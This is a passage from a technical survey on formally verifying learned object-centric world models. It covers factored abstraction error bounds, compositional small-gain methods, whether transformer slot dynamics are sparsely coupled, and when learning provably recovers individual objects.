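The formula gives a much worse result for a whole scene. Ten such objects have a joint mixing rate of at most about 0.01 even if they never interact, because two opposite arrangements rarely lead to the same next arrangement. Boyen and Koller recover the rate of 0.2 for independent objects by using the product form of the approximate belief. For interacting parts, they prove a rate of at least $(\mu/r)^q$, where each part depends on at most $r$ parts and influences at most $q$, counting itself.

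In the ring of ten objects, $r = q = 2$, so if every local rule has $\mu = 0.2$, the rate is at least 0.01 and the error is at most $100\varepsilon$. If every object depends on every other, $r = q = 10$ and the guaranteed rate falls to about $10^{-17}$. The error bound is then about $10^{17}\varepsilon$, which is too large to be useful.

The method worked far better in tests than these bounds suggest. On a model of freeway traffic with ten variables in two weakly linked groups of five, it ran 15 times as fast as exact inference, with an average error of 0.0007. On a model of a water purification plant, it ran 31 times as fast, with an average error of 0.006. The error depended heavily on the choice of groups. On the traffic model, the two natural groups gave an average error of 0.0006, splitting them further gave 0.015, and a grouping that ignored the coupling graph gave 0.13. A learned latent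 state that divides the scene in the wrong places could lead to similar errors.

A proof has to use the bound rather than the test results, and for the two natural groups Boyen and Koller calculate a guaranteed mixing rate of only $4 \times 10^{-8}$, so the bound on the accumulated error is 25 million times the error of a single step. This bound also applies only on average over possible observations, and they warn that the error can be large after an unlikely sequence. Even a relative entropy of 0.0007 guarantees the probability of an event only to within about two percentage points, which is too coarse to rule out a one-in-a-million accident. For a fact that never changes, such as which of two closed drawers holds a knife, the mixing rate is zero, and the theorem does not guarantee that a mistake about it will ever fade.

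### Partitioning one dimension at a time

The work by Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues is the most direct constructive answer to the sceptic, because it produces a finite abstraction in factored form with a proved error bound. They start from a process with $n$ continuous variables whose equations are known, in which independent noise drives each variable. The construction has four steps:

1. Project the safe set onto each dimension, which gives a range of values for each variable.
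2. Divide each range into bins and choose one representative point in each bin.
3. Draw an arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$ if the present value of $i$ affects the next value of $j$.
4. For each variable, calculate the probability of landing in each bin from every combination of its parents' representative points. An extra value records that the variable has left its safe range.

The result is a dynamic Bayesian network with one table per variable, and nobody ever writes out the joint transition matrix. If the safe set is a box that the bins fill exactly, the abstraction's probability of staying safe for $N$ steps differs from the true one by at most

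$$N \sum_{i=1}^{n} O_i\, \delta_i .$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the width of the widest bin for variable $i$. The weight $O_i$ measures how strongly variable $i$ influences the next values of all the variables, with one term for each outgoing arrow. (A safe set of another shape adds a term for the mismatch at its edges.) The errors add up over dimensions, so a variable with little influence can have wide bins.

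Their numerical comparison uses a chain in which each variable's next value is the sum of its present value, the present value of the variable before it in the chain, and noise. The safe range is −1 to 1 for every variable, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the probability of staying safe for ten steps must be correct to within 0.2. They calculated the following requirements from the formulas and did not run the computations. The last column gives the requirements for an earlier method that lays a uniform grid over the whole space.

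| Dimensions | Bins per dimension, factored | Entries in local tables | Operations, factored | Operations, uniform grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2 \times 10^3$ | $1.5 \times 10^6$ | $2.9 \times 10^7$ | $2.9 \times 10^7$ |
| 2 | $3.6 \times 10^3$ | $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 3 | $6.0 \times 10^3$ | $4.4 \times 10^{11}$ | $8.0 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{30}$ |
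| 4 | $8.5 \times 10^3$ | $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{45}$ |
| 6 | $1.3 \times 10^4$ | $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{30}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{82}$ |
| 8 | $1.8 \times 10^4$ | $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{40}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{129}$ |

At four dimensions, the uniform grid needs $4.8 \times 10^{43}$ stored entries, while the local tables need $1.8 \times 10^{12}$. The saving comes from a tighter error bound and from factored storage. The older, looser bound requires 290,000 bins per dimension, and the tighter one requires 8,500. With 8,500 bins, a joint transition matrix would still have about $2.7 \times 10^{31}$ entries, so the tighter bound accounts for roughly twelve of the orders of magnitude saved and factored storage for the other nineteen.

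Although the local tables keep the model small, the sceptic is right about this algorithm's running time. The number of operations grows more than 40,000-fold with each added dimension, because the backward calculation must still find $V_k$ for every combination of bins. With $b$ bins per dimension, the published counts match $2nN\,b^{n+1}$. At four dimensions, $V_k$ alone has about $5 \times 10^{15}$ values, far more than all the local tables together. A computer performing $10^{15}$ operations per second would need 40 days for four dimensions and more than 5,000 years for five.

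Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues conclude that their method can handle at least twice as many dimensions with the same resources. If resources are measured in operations, this is true only for operation counts too large for anyone to run. The uniform grid needs $3.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations for two dimensions, and with that many the factored method can handle three dimensions but not four.

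The example also allows a large error, since few people would accept being off by 0.2 in the probability of an accident. Reducing the error to 0.002 would take 100 times as many bins per dimension and, at four dimensions, $10^{10}$ times as many operations. In linear systems like this one, the weights $O_i$ are inversely proportional to the variance of the noise, so reducing the noise's standard deviation to a tenth also takes 100 times as many bins. A world model that predicts almost deterministically would therefore be harder to abstract in this way than a noisy one. Objects whose noise is correlated, like two mugs after a collision, have to share a block, and that block needs a joint table again.

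### Abstracting one subsystem at a time

Another line of work avoids the joint calculation by abstracting each subsystem separately and treating its neighbours' influence as an input. It then proves that the errors stay bounded when the abstractions are connected. This is difficult because each subsystem's error disturbs its neighbours, whose errors can in turn affect it.

Swikir and Zamani (2018), in *Compositional Synthesis of Finite Abstractions for Networks of Systems*, deal with this through a small-gain condition. Let $e_i$ be the mismatch between subsystem $i$ and its abstraction. In a simplified form with constant gains, each subsystem must satisfy

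$$e_i^{\text{next}} \le \max\big\{\sigma_i e_i,\; \max_{j \ne i} g_{ij} e_j,\; \varepsilon_i\big\}, \qquad \sigma_i < 1.$$

The gain $g_{ij}$ is the factor by which a mismatch in $j$ can reappear in $i$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ comes from rounding to a finite grid. The small-gain condition is that the gains around every cycle of influences multiply to less than 1. If object A doubles the errors it receives from B, and B passes on 40% of the errors it receives from A, the product is 0.8 and the condition holds. If B passes on 60%, the product is 1.2 and the condition fails. When the condition holds, a rescaled maximum of the separate mismatches bounds the mismatch of the whole network, and the bound doesn't grow with time.

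Dissipativity conditions serve the same purpose by treating mismatch rather like energy. Each subsystem stores some, and a supply function limits how much its neighbours can add in one step. If a weighted total of these supplies can never be positive, the network cannot generate mismatch. Swikir and Zamani compare their method with an earlier dissipativity-based one, whose error bound is a weighted sum over subsystems and therefore grows with the network. Their own bound depends on the worst subsystem, so adding more subsystems of the same kind does not change it.

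In their main case study, 1,000 rooms form a circle, and each room has its own heater and exchanges heat with its two neighbours. A controller must keep every room between 19 and 21 °C while it is −1 °C outside. With a grid of 0.01 degrees, building the abstraction of one room took 0.048 seconds and finding a controller for it took 0.001 seconds. The allowed range has 201 grid values per room, or about $10^{2303}$ combinations for the building, but the method never has to consider the rooms jointly.

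The largest mismatch in the building has the same bound however many rooms there are. The model computes a room's next temperature with a weight of 0.45 on each neighbour and at most 0.055 on the room itself. These weights sum to at most 0.955, so under the same heating the largest mismatch shrinks by at least 4.5% per step before rounding adds at most 0.01 degrees. It therefore never exceeds about 0.22 degrees.

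The property also has to split into separate requirements. "Every room stays between 19 and 21 °C" gives one requirement per room, so Swikir and Zamani could design each controller on the assumption that the neighbouring rooms meet theirs. A limit on the building's total power consumption would be harder to split.

Their other case study shows that dense coupling does not always make abstraction impractical. Each of the 1,000 components influences every other, yet building the abstraction of one component took 0.9 seconds. However, the strength of each link is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours, which keeps the total influence on a component at 0.1. A small-gain argument can take advantage of weak links, whereas a transition table has to list the values of every parent, however weak its influence.

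Heated rooms suit this approach unusually well because heat loss makes temperature differences shrink. Swikir and Zamani similarly require that a suitable controller can make every subsystem's trajectories converge from different starting states. Mugs on a table don't converge by themselves. A mug stays where someone pushes it, so an error in its position persists, and a small error in the angle of a collision can become a large error in where both mugs end up. Small-gain conditions will probably fail for scenes with many collisions. Swikir and Zamani point to other compositional methods that require no stability or limits on gains, but these guarantee only that the abstraction includes all the real behaviour, so spurious counterexamples can still prevent a proof.

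### What this means for ten objects

Suppose the ten objects move independently, and the property to verify is that no two of them ever collide. A collision always involves a pair, and there are 45 pairs with 100 joint states each. The verifier can check each pair separately and cover 4,500 states instead of $10^{10}$. Objects stop moving independently once they collide, but the proof only has to exclude the first collision. An eleventh object adds ten pairs, or 1,000 states, so the number of states to check grows quadratically. If collisions are possible but unlikely, the sum of the 45 pairs' collision probabilities is an upper bound on the chance of any collision.

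Properties that involve more objects at once take more computation to check. If a shelf can hold three objects, it is overloaded exactly when some group of four is on it. Ten objects form 210 such groups with 10,000 joint states each, or 2.1 million in total. For a property that depends on the exact arrangement of all ten objects, this approach saves no computation. Independence is also easy to lose. If a robot decides how to move one mug after looking at the others, the mugs no longer move independently, and the verifier has to include the robot's policy in the coupling graph.

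Interchangeable objects save work even when they all interact, as long as the dynamics and the property treat every object alike. The number of ways to distribute $n$ identical objects among $m$ states is

$$\binom{n+m-1}{n},$$

which gives the 92,378 mentioned earlier for $n = m = 10$. An eleventh object raises it to 167,960, less than double, whereas the number of joint states would grow tenfold. Twenty objects have about ten million arrangements instead of $10^{20}$.

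This saving depends on exact symmetry. If the property singles out one mug, the count rises to 486,200, and five mugs with five bowls have about four million arrangements. Even with exact symmetry, merging different orders of ten objects can reduce the number of states by a factor of at most $10!$, or about 3.6 million. With 100 states per object instead of ten, symmetry leaves about $4 \times 10^{13}$ of the $10^{20}$ joint states, still far too many to list.

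If all ten objects are different and each depends on all the others, neither kind of saving is available. The local tables then have the $10^{12}$ entries counted in the opening section, a hundred times the number of joint states that factoring was meant to keep the verifier from listing. Only weak links or some other regularity could still help. A slot model whose transformer connects every slot to every other starts from this coupling graph.

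## Whether learned dynamics are sparsely coupled

Factoring saves verification work only if each object's next state depends on few other objects. This seems true of everyday scenes, where a mug usually stays where it is whatever happens to a bowl at the other end of the table. A learned model of the same scene may still make the mug's next state depend on the bowl, because the network computes that state from all its inputs, and ordinary training doesn't penalize dependence on irrelevant slots if the predictions are accurate.

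### Why attention connects everything

In a transformer over slots, slot $i$ collects information from every slot $j$ with the weight

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the match score between the two. An exponential is never zero, so every weight is positive. Suppose that a mug's slot has a score of 5 with the hand about to push it and 0 with each of nine other slots. The hand gets 94% of the weight and the others get 0.6% each. A change in any of the nine still changes the mug's predicted state, unless the effects happen to cancel exactly. The coupling graph is therefore complete, and more training doesn't make it sparse. C-SWM's graph network is complete by design.

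Some models have "causal" in their names without having sparser dynamics. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, introduced a planner called COMET in June 2026. In its world model, each slot attends to all the slots in the present and earlier frames. The "object-causal" attention, taken from STICA, is only in the networks that choose actions and estimate values. These networks give each object $k$ a relevance score $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1 and multiply the attention between objects $k$ and $l$ by

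$$\alpha_k \alpha_l + (1-\alpha_k)(1-\alpha_l).$$

Even with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is 0.18, which weakens the link but does not remove it. COMET had a higher average task score than its baselines early in training across eight tasks, but that is evidence about decision-making, not about whether the learned dynamics are sparsely coupled. Vakhitov and colleagues call the scores that set the factor relevance weights, not causal effects, and leave extending the mechanism to the transition model for future work.

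### What it takes to drop an edge

An obvious remedy is to treat small attention weights as zero. But a small weight can have a large effect. *How Smooth Is Attention?* derives how the output of one attention layer responds to a small change in its inputs. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), the derivative of output $i$ with respect to another token $x_j$ is

$$P_{ij}\, V\big[I + (x_j - m_i)(A x_i)^{\top}\big], \qquad m_i = \sum_k P_{ik}\, x_k,$$

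where $V$ and $A$ are learned matrices. Its size is therefore at most $P_{ij}\lVert V\rVert\,(1 + \lVert x_j - m_i\rVert\,\lVert A x_i\rVert)$. The second term in the brackets is there because changing $x_j$ also changes how much attention it gets. If $\lVert V\rVert = 1$ and the two lengths are 10 and 5, the bracket equals 51, and a weight of 0.6% could pass on about a third of a small change.

A small weight may also reflect a real interaction. Biza and colleagues trained a model of a simulated robot that stacks cubes. The model uses attention weights to represent how much each action affects each cube. When the robot placed a cube on a tower, the cubes below it received low but nonzero weights. The researchers think this is because placing a cube can move the ones underneath. Setting small weights to zero could have removed this link, which matters for predicting whether the tower falls.

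To drop an edge soundly, a verifier needs a bound on its influence over a whole region of states $R$. Let $F_i$ be the model's prediction for object $i$, and define

$$\beta_{ij} = \max_{s,\,s'} \lVert F_i(s) - F_i(s')\rVert,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ range over pairs of states in $R$ that differ only in slot $j$. The verifier can then replace the omitted slots with fixed reference values, one after another. If $R$ allows every combination of slot values in given ranges, the total error in the prediction for object $i$ is at most

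$$\delta_i = \sum_{j\ \text{omitted}} \beta_{ij}.$$

The abstraction remains sound if each object's predicted next state is widened by $\delta_i$, a bound on the total effect of the omitted edges on object $i$. Suppose there are ten objects, and the model predicts each one from its own state and that of one neighbour. This omits eight edges per object. If each omitted edge could shift a mug's predicted position by half a millimetre, the prediction must be widened by 4 mm per step, which adds up to 8 cm over twenty steps even if the dynamics never amplify an error.

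The derivative formula is a starting point for computing such bounds, but it describes one layer at one state. The verifier must find the derivative's largest value over the region and then combine the layers. Tokens must also stay bounded, and the normalisation layers in practical transformers help with this. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that a variant which scores tokens by their distance has a finite bound for all inputs, provided that queries and keys use the same weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a bound that gets tighter when each token puts nearly all its attention in one place. This bound would be tighter for a mug sitting alone. It is probably loosest as a hand approaches, because the mug's attention has to move from one slot to another.

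A hard mask, which sets some connections to exactly zero, looks like a way round all this. The best-known example is SPARTAN, a sparse transformer world model by Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*. It draws each connection at random, with a probability that depends on the match between the two tokens, and multiplies the attention by the result:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^{\top} k_j)\big), \qquad h_i = \frac{\sum_j A_{ij}\, e^{q_i^{\top}k_j/\sqrt{d}}\; v_j}{\sum_l e^{q_i^{\top}k_l/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

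Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. With several layers, object $j$ could also reach object $i$ through a third object, so Lei and colleagues count the routes by multiplying the layers' masks together:

$$\bar A = (A^{L} + I)\cdots(A^{1} + I).$$

If $\bar A_{ij} = 0$, no route carries $j$'s value vector to $i$.

Even so, a zero in this matrix does not make $\beta_{ij}$ zero, because the denominator includes the masked tokens. If the only visible object contributes 5 to that sum and a masked one contributes 1, the visible object's weight is 5/6. If the masked object changes and its term rises to 5, the weight falls to 1/2. Summing over only the unmasked tokens would fix this. The mask also depends on $k_j$, so moving object $j$ can switch the edge back on. This is harder to fix. And because $\sigma$ never reaches zero, each edge always has some chance of appearing.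 A verifier could replace the random draw with a fixed cut-off, or add the probability of a stray edge to the allowed probability of failure. Either way, it must prove that the score stays low enough throughout the region.

### Coupling that comes and goes

The mask depends on the state because physical interactions do. For example, two billiard balls affect each other's next positions only when they are about to collide. Lei and colleagues distinguish a global graph, which includes every interaction that could ever happen, from a local graph for the present state. They argue that the global graph is close to complete in most realistic scenes.

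Even rare contact can eventually connect nearly every pair of objects in the global graph. In the simulated collisions in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026), two objects touched in about 1.5 of 30 frames, or 5%. Suppose there were ten mugs, and each of the 45 pairs had a 5% chance of being in contact in each frame, independently of other frames. On average, only about two pairs would touch in a given frame, but after 100 frames each pair would have a 99.4% chance of having touched at least once.

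A table with a fixed set of parents gains nothing from this kind of sparsity, because it has to list every object that could ever matter. Strictly speaking, the dependence never disappears, since whether two mugs are close depends on both their positions. To exploit the sparsity, the verifier has to divide the state space into regions and use a different graph in each. In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) define local graphs this way for the influence of physical parameters, such as an object's mass. An edge is absent only if the relevant derivative is zero throughout the region. Their definition requires smooth dynamics, so it does not cover collisions that change velocities instantly.

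Local graphs help most when the verifier has tight bounds on every object's position. Suppose two mugs are 20 cm apart, each position is uncertain by 1 cm in either direction, and this uncertainty grows by 1 cm per step. After nine steps the verifier can no longer exclude contact and must restore the edge between them. Treating every pattern of contacts as a separate case avoids this, but 45 pairs have $2^{45}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, patterns. Geometry rules out most of them, but verification still requires proving which ones.

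### How accurate the learned graphs are

Studies of learned graphs have measured average edge accuracy, or something less direct. A learned graph can be right about most edges on average without any bound on the ones it leaves out.

SPARTAN is trained to find a sparse graph by minimising the expected number of routes between objects, on condition that the prediction loss is no higher than that of a fully connected model. An ordinary transformer's training doesn't penalise unnecessary connections. The model can predict correctly as long as some attention reaches the right object, even if the rest goes to irrelevant ones, so no threshold is guaranteed to separate real edges from spurious ones.

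Lei and colleagues tested the model on a version of Pong with altered dynamics, on a 2D physics game called CREATE and on recorded traffic. For the two games, they used the true object masks to build the slots. They scored each graph by how many edges someone would have to add or remove to correct it:

| Method | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Transformer with thresholded attention | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
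| One fixed graph for all states | 5.42 | 8.77 | – |

The transformer did much worse even though Lei and colleagues used the true graphs to choose its threshold, which nobody could do in practice. Despite its sparsity, SPARTAN's predictions were about as accurate as the transformer's. The reference graphs for traffic came from human labels, which Lei and colleagues call subjective.

These are good results for interpreting a model, but the graphs still have more than one wrong edge on average. The score also counts missing and spurious edges equally, although a missing edge is worse for verification because it can make the proof wrong, while a spurious one only adds computation. SPARTAN's training could well favour omitting edges where interactions are rare. If ignoring an interaction adds 1 to the loss in one transition out of 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0001, and the penalty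 on routes may outweigh that. Lei and colleagues do not prove that the method finds the true local graph.

FIOC-WM, by Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, starts from pixels instead of true masks. It applies Slot Attention to features from a pretrained vision network and predicts the changing part $d^i$ of each object's state, such as its position, as

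$$d^i_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t, c^i, a_t, \epsilon_t) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t, d^j_t, c^j, \delta_t).$$

Here $c^i$ holds the object's fixed properties, $a_t$ is the action, $\epsilon_t$ and $\delta_t$ are noise, and $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ is the set of objects interacting with $i$ at time $t$. Feng and colleagues tried several ways to find this set. One learns a random mask for each pair of objects. Another predicts object $j$'s next state with and without object $i$, and draws an edge if including $i$ adds enough information.

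They measured graph accuracy only in Sprites-World, an environment of simple 2D shapes. The errors below are normalised, so lower is better and the number of objects does not inflate them automatically:

| Objects | Learned masks | Information test | Thresholded attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

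In a separate generalisation test with ten objects, the learned masks had an error of 0.32 and thresholded attention 0.48. Both the learned masks and the information test beat attention at every object count in the table, but all three got worse as objects were added, and a verifier needs the graph most when there are many objects. If the error is normalised by the number of ordered pairs, as is common, about 19 of the 72 possible edges among nine objects were wrong. Even a low error would prove little in a sparse scene, because when only 5% of pairs interact, a graph with no edges has an error of just 0.05 despite missing every interaction.

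The information test shows especially clearly how an average can hide a rare effect. It measures

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t \setminus s^i_t)}\right]$$

and, in Sprites-World, draws an edge above a threshold of 0.02. Suppose that $i$ hits $j$ in one transition out of 1,000, and that knowing about $i$ then makes the observed outcome 148 times as probable. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the average is 0.005 and the test finds no edge.

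Learned graphs can still be useful for control. When Feng and colleagues replaced theirs with a complete graph, the success rate on a task from Libero, a robot manipulation benchmark, fell from 81% to 63%.

In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a test that avoids averaging over states. They use a learned model to estimate how probable the observed outcome for one object would have been if another object had not existed, and draw an edge if the log-probability drops by more than a threshold. This is closer to measuring $\beta_{ij}$, because it changes one object and measures the effect on another. But it covers only the states in the data, and it only removes the object instead of testing every position it could have had. The model must also predict scenes with objects missing, which may be unlike its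 training data. Chuck and colleagues warn that this can produce false interactions, and they train mainly on data in which different objects are present in different episodes.

Two models from September 2026 get sparsity more directly. *World-as-Graph* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) connects each slot to the $K$ slots whose vectors are most similar to its own. This makes the graph sparse by construction, but similarity may be a poor guide to influence. Two identical mugs at opposite ends of a table may be more similar to each other than either is to the hand pushing it. The selection also compares all the slots, so a change in an unselected slot can make it replace a selected one. The paper's evidence for the design is better performance in visual reasoning and robot manipulation.

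*Modeling What Changes* (Thakkar, Shah and Gote, 2026) instead predicts which objects will move and copies the rest unchanged. The model was given the true object states in simulated pushing with three to eight boxes, and 92 to 97% of the boxes it marked as moving did move. Increasing the penalty on predicted changes reduced the share of real movements it caught from 81% to 71%. For the boxes that did move, its predictions were hardly better than assuming no motion. Sparse change also doesn't imply sparse coupling, because the decision about each box uses a summary of all the others, so every box can still affect every prediction.

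### What happens inside a model at contact

In a June 2026 study, Liu and Chen studied whether models treat contact differently from free motion. They generated 900 two-object sequences, 300 each of free motion, collisions and occlusions. They trained three kinds of network (a recurrent one, a small transformer and a latent state-space model) to predict eight frames from the previous eight. The networks received object positions and velocities, but no contact labels.

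Afterwards, Liu and Chen fitted a linear readout to find a direction in the hidden state associated with contact. In the state-space model, the contact readout rose around the moment of collision while the readout for ordinary motion fell. Removing the contact direction raised prediction error in the frames around contact by 0.00317 ± 0.00056 on average, with an increase in all nine combinations of three networks and three random seeds. For comparison, the networks' ordinary error over the whole test set was between 0.0001 and 0.00025. Removing a random direction also raised the error, but by 0.00182 less.

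This result supports the idea that learned dynamics contain something specific to contact and use it when objects touch. It is consistent with state-dependent coupling, but Liu and Chen measured sensitivity to a direction in the whole hidden state, not the effect of one object on another. There were also only two objects, so a sparse model had no third object's influence to leave out. They state that the result does not imply separate physical modules or isolated causal circuits.

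### Why small influences are hard to certify

More ordinary recordings may not provide the missing bounds. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies how an agent's action interacts with an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind. If the spread of outcomes changes with the action, ordinary recordings are enough to flag a large interaction. Certifying that an interaction is small requires another source of information, such as a simulator, paired trials or knowledge of where the disturbance enters. The same probably applies to pairs of objects, because a recording shows what happened to a mug with a bowl in one place, but not what would have happened if the bowl had been somewhere else.

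A learned world model makes paired trials easy, because anyone can change one slot and run the model again. But the difference observed in each trial is only a lower bound on $\beta_{ij}$. A verifier needs an upper bound, which requires analysing the network over the whole region. That bound would apply only to the model's dynamics, and the real bowl could still affect the real mug more than the model predicts.

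## When learning provably recovers the objects

A coupling graph over slots helps a verifier only if each slot describes one object. Suppose a scene contains two mugs that never interact, each described by one number, and in every step the numbers change to $a' = 0.9a$ and $b' = 0.5b$. If a model keeps $a$ and $b$ in separate slots, its graph has no arrows between them. Another model might store $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$ instead. It has exactly the same information, but its dynamics are

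$$u' = 0.7u + 0.2v, \qquad v' = 0.2u + 0.7v.$$

Each slot now depends on the other, so a verifier would have to search them jointly even though the mugs are independent.

Whether training finds $a$ and $b$ or some mixture of them is a question of identifiability. The true factors are identifiable if every model that perfectly fits the data recovers them, apart from specified differences such as the order of the slots.

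### Why data alone cannot settle it

Without further assumptions, the factors are not identifiable. Suppose a model samples two independent standard Gaussian variables, $a$ and $b$, and turns them into an image with a function $f$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which are also independent standard Gaussians. A second model can sample these two variables, rotate them back and apply $f$. Both models produce the same distribution of images, so they cannot be distinguished with any amount of image data.

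The same problem arises with other distributions. Given two independent continuous variables, one can stretch each into a Gaussian, rotate the pair and undo the stretching. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) give an example in which the angle of rotation depends on the distance from the centre, which mixes the coordinates nonlinearly but leaves their distribution unchanged. They credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) with the general result that independence alone cannot identify the factors behind an unrestricted nonlinear function.

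Researchers have added three kinds of assumptions. The first restricts the distribution of the factors, for example by requiring them to be independent given some extra variable. The second assumes richer data, such as pairs of images from before and after a change to the scene. The third restricts the function that renders the scene. This kind suits objects best because the objects in a scene are rarely independent (a coffee cup, for instance, makes a table more likely).

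### One pixel, one object

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) took the third route in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* and proved what they describe as the first identifiability result for object-centric representations. In their setting, a scene has $K$ objects, each described by a true slot $z_k$ of $M$ numbers. A renderer $f$ turns the slots into an image $x = f(z)$. The renderer must be a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so each image corresponds to exactly one setting of the slots. Objects may be correlated in any way, as long as every combination of slot values is possible.

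The renderer must meet two conditions. The first is compositionality, which means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. Let $I_k(z)$ be the set of pixels that respond to a small change in slot $k$:

$$I_k(z) = \Big\{n : \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}(z) \neq 0\Big\}, \qquad I_k(z) \cap I_j(z) = \varnothing \ \text{ for } k \neq j.$$

This prevents two slots from sharing a pixel, but one slot could still render two separate things. The second condition, irreducibility, rules that out. Let $Jf_S$ be the Jacobian of the pixels in a set $S$, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to all the latent numbers. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which those pixels can change. Irreducibility requires that for every split of an object's pixels into two non-empty parts $S_1$ and $S_2$,

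$$\operatorname{rank} Jf_{S_1 \cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} Jf_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} Jf_{S_2}.$$

In other words, any two parts of an object must share information. The left half of a mug helps predict the position of the right half, but not the position of the bowl.

The goal is for the encoder to achieve slot identifiability, which means that for every true slot $z_k$, exactly one learned slot $\hat z_j$ satisfies $\hat z_j = h_k(z_k)$ in all scenes, where $h_k$ is a diffeomorphism. The learned slot then contains all the information about its object and none about any other. Brady and colleagues prove that if the true renderer is compositional and irreducible, any invertible encoder whose decoder is also compositional achieves slot identifiability. The theorem assumes that the model has exactly as many latent dimensions as the true scene.

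### A camera with six pixels

A tiny example shows why the conditions work. Mug A has two properties, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and mug B has $b_1$ and $b_2$. A camera records six pixels:

$$x_1 = a_1,\quad x_2 = a_2,\quad x_3 = a_1 + a_2,\quad x_4 = b_1,\quad x_5 = b_2,\quad x_6 = b_1 + b_2.$$

Each pixel depends on one mug, so the renderer is compositional. Mug A's three pixels have rank 2, because two numbers determine them all. Any split puts one pixel on one side, with rank 1, and two on the other, with rank 2. These ranks add up to 3, more than the rank of all three pixels together, so mug A is irreducible. The same is true of mug B.

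Now suppose a model has two slots of two numbers each, and every pixel depends on only one slot. There are 64 ways to assign the six pixels to the slots. A slot that rendered all of mug A and one pixel of mug B would need three independent numbers, but it has only two. If the slots divided mug A between them, they would need at least five numbers in total, three for A and two for B, but they have only four. Only two assignments are left, and both give each mug its own slot.

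Irreducibility is essential here. Without $x_3$ and $x_6$, every remaining pixel would carry its own number, so all six ways of giving two pixels to each slot would work, including the four that mix the mugs.

The general proof uses the same counting in an argument by contradiction. Because the true renderer and the learned decoder produce the same images, any set of pixels has the same rank under both. Each whole object has rank $M$. Suppose a learned slot renders pixels from two objects. It can't render all of one object and part of another, since that would take more than $M$ numbers. It must therefore render only part of each, and other slots must render the rest. Under a compositional decoder, the ranks of parts rendered by different slots add up, so the ranks of each object's parts must total $M$. But by irreducibility, they total more than $M$.

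This argument covers one scene at a time. Brady and colleagues use continuity to show that a learned slot keeps the same object in every scene. The assignment could change only by jumping, but the derivatives that determine it vary smoothly, so it stays the same.

### Whether trained models meet the conditions

The theorem can also be written as a training objective. Brady and colleagues measure violations of compositionality with a quantity they call the compositional contrast:

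$$C_{\text{comp}}(\hat f, z) = \sum_n \sum_{k<j} \Big\lVert \frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial z_k}(z) \Big\rVert \Big\lVert \frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial z_j}(z) \Big\rVert .$$

The contrast is a sum over pixels, and a pixel adds to it only if it responds to at least two slots. If the reconstruction error plus a positive multiple of this contrast averages exactly zero, the encoder slot-identifies the objects.

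They first tested this on synthetic data, with 180 models that had two, three or five slots. They scored each model by how well its best-matching learned slot predicted each true slot, minus how well the learned slots predicted other objects. Models that reduced both reconstruction error and contrast scored high, while those with high contrast did worse.

They then trained Slot Attention, an older slot model called MONet and a simple additive autoencoder on images of two to four coloured shapes. The contrast fell during training in all three models, although their training objectives do not penalise it, and scores tended to rise as contrast and reconstruction error fell. The theorem therefore has some predictive value for models that do not satisfy its assumptions exactly.

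In the same experiment, each slot had 16 numbers to represent a shape with five properties, and the slots in all three architectures also contained information about a second object. Brady and colleagues suggest that the decoder ignores this leaked information, which would explain why the objects still look cleanly separated in the reconstructed images. But a transition network takes the slots themselves as input and might use the leaked information. Lower contrast did little to reduce the leakage, so Brady and colleagues conclude that the slots' capacity must also be limited. The slots in Slot-MPC and Causal-JEPA are eight times as large as those in this experiment.

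### Combinations that training never showed

No training set can include all $10^{10}$ joint states of the ten-object scene, but ten images are enough to show every object in each of its states. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) ask when it is enough for training scenes to include every possible value of each slot, but not every combination of values. For example, two mugs might appear at every height, but always at roughly the same height as each other.

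The decoder has to render new combinations correctly, and for this they require it to be additive:

$$\hat f(\hat z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \varphi_k(\hat z_k).$$

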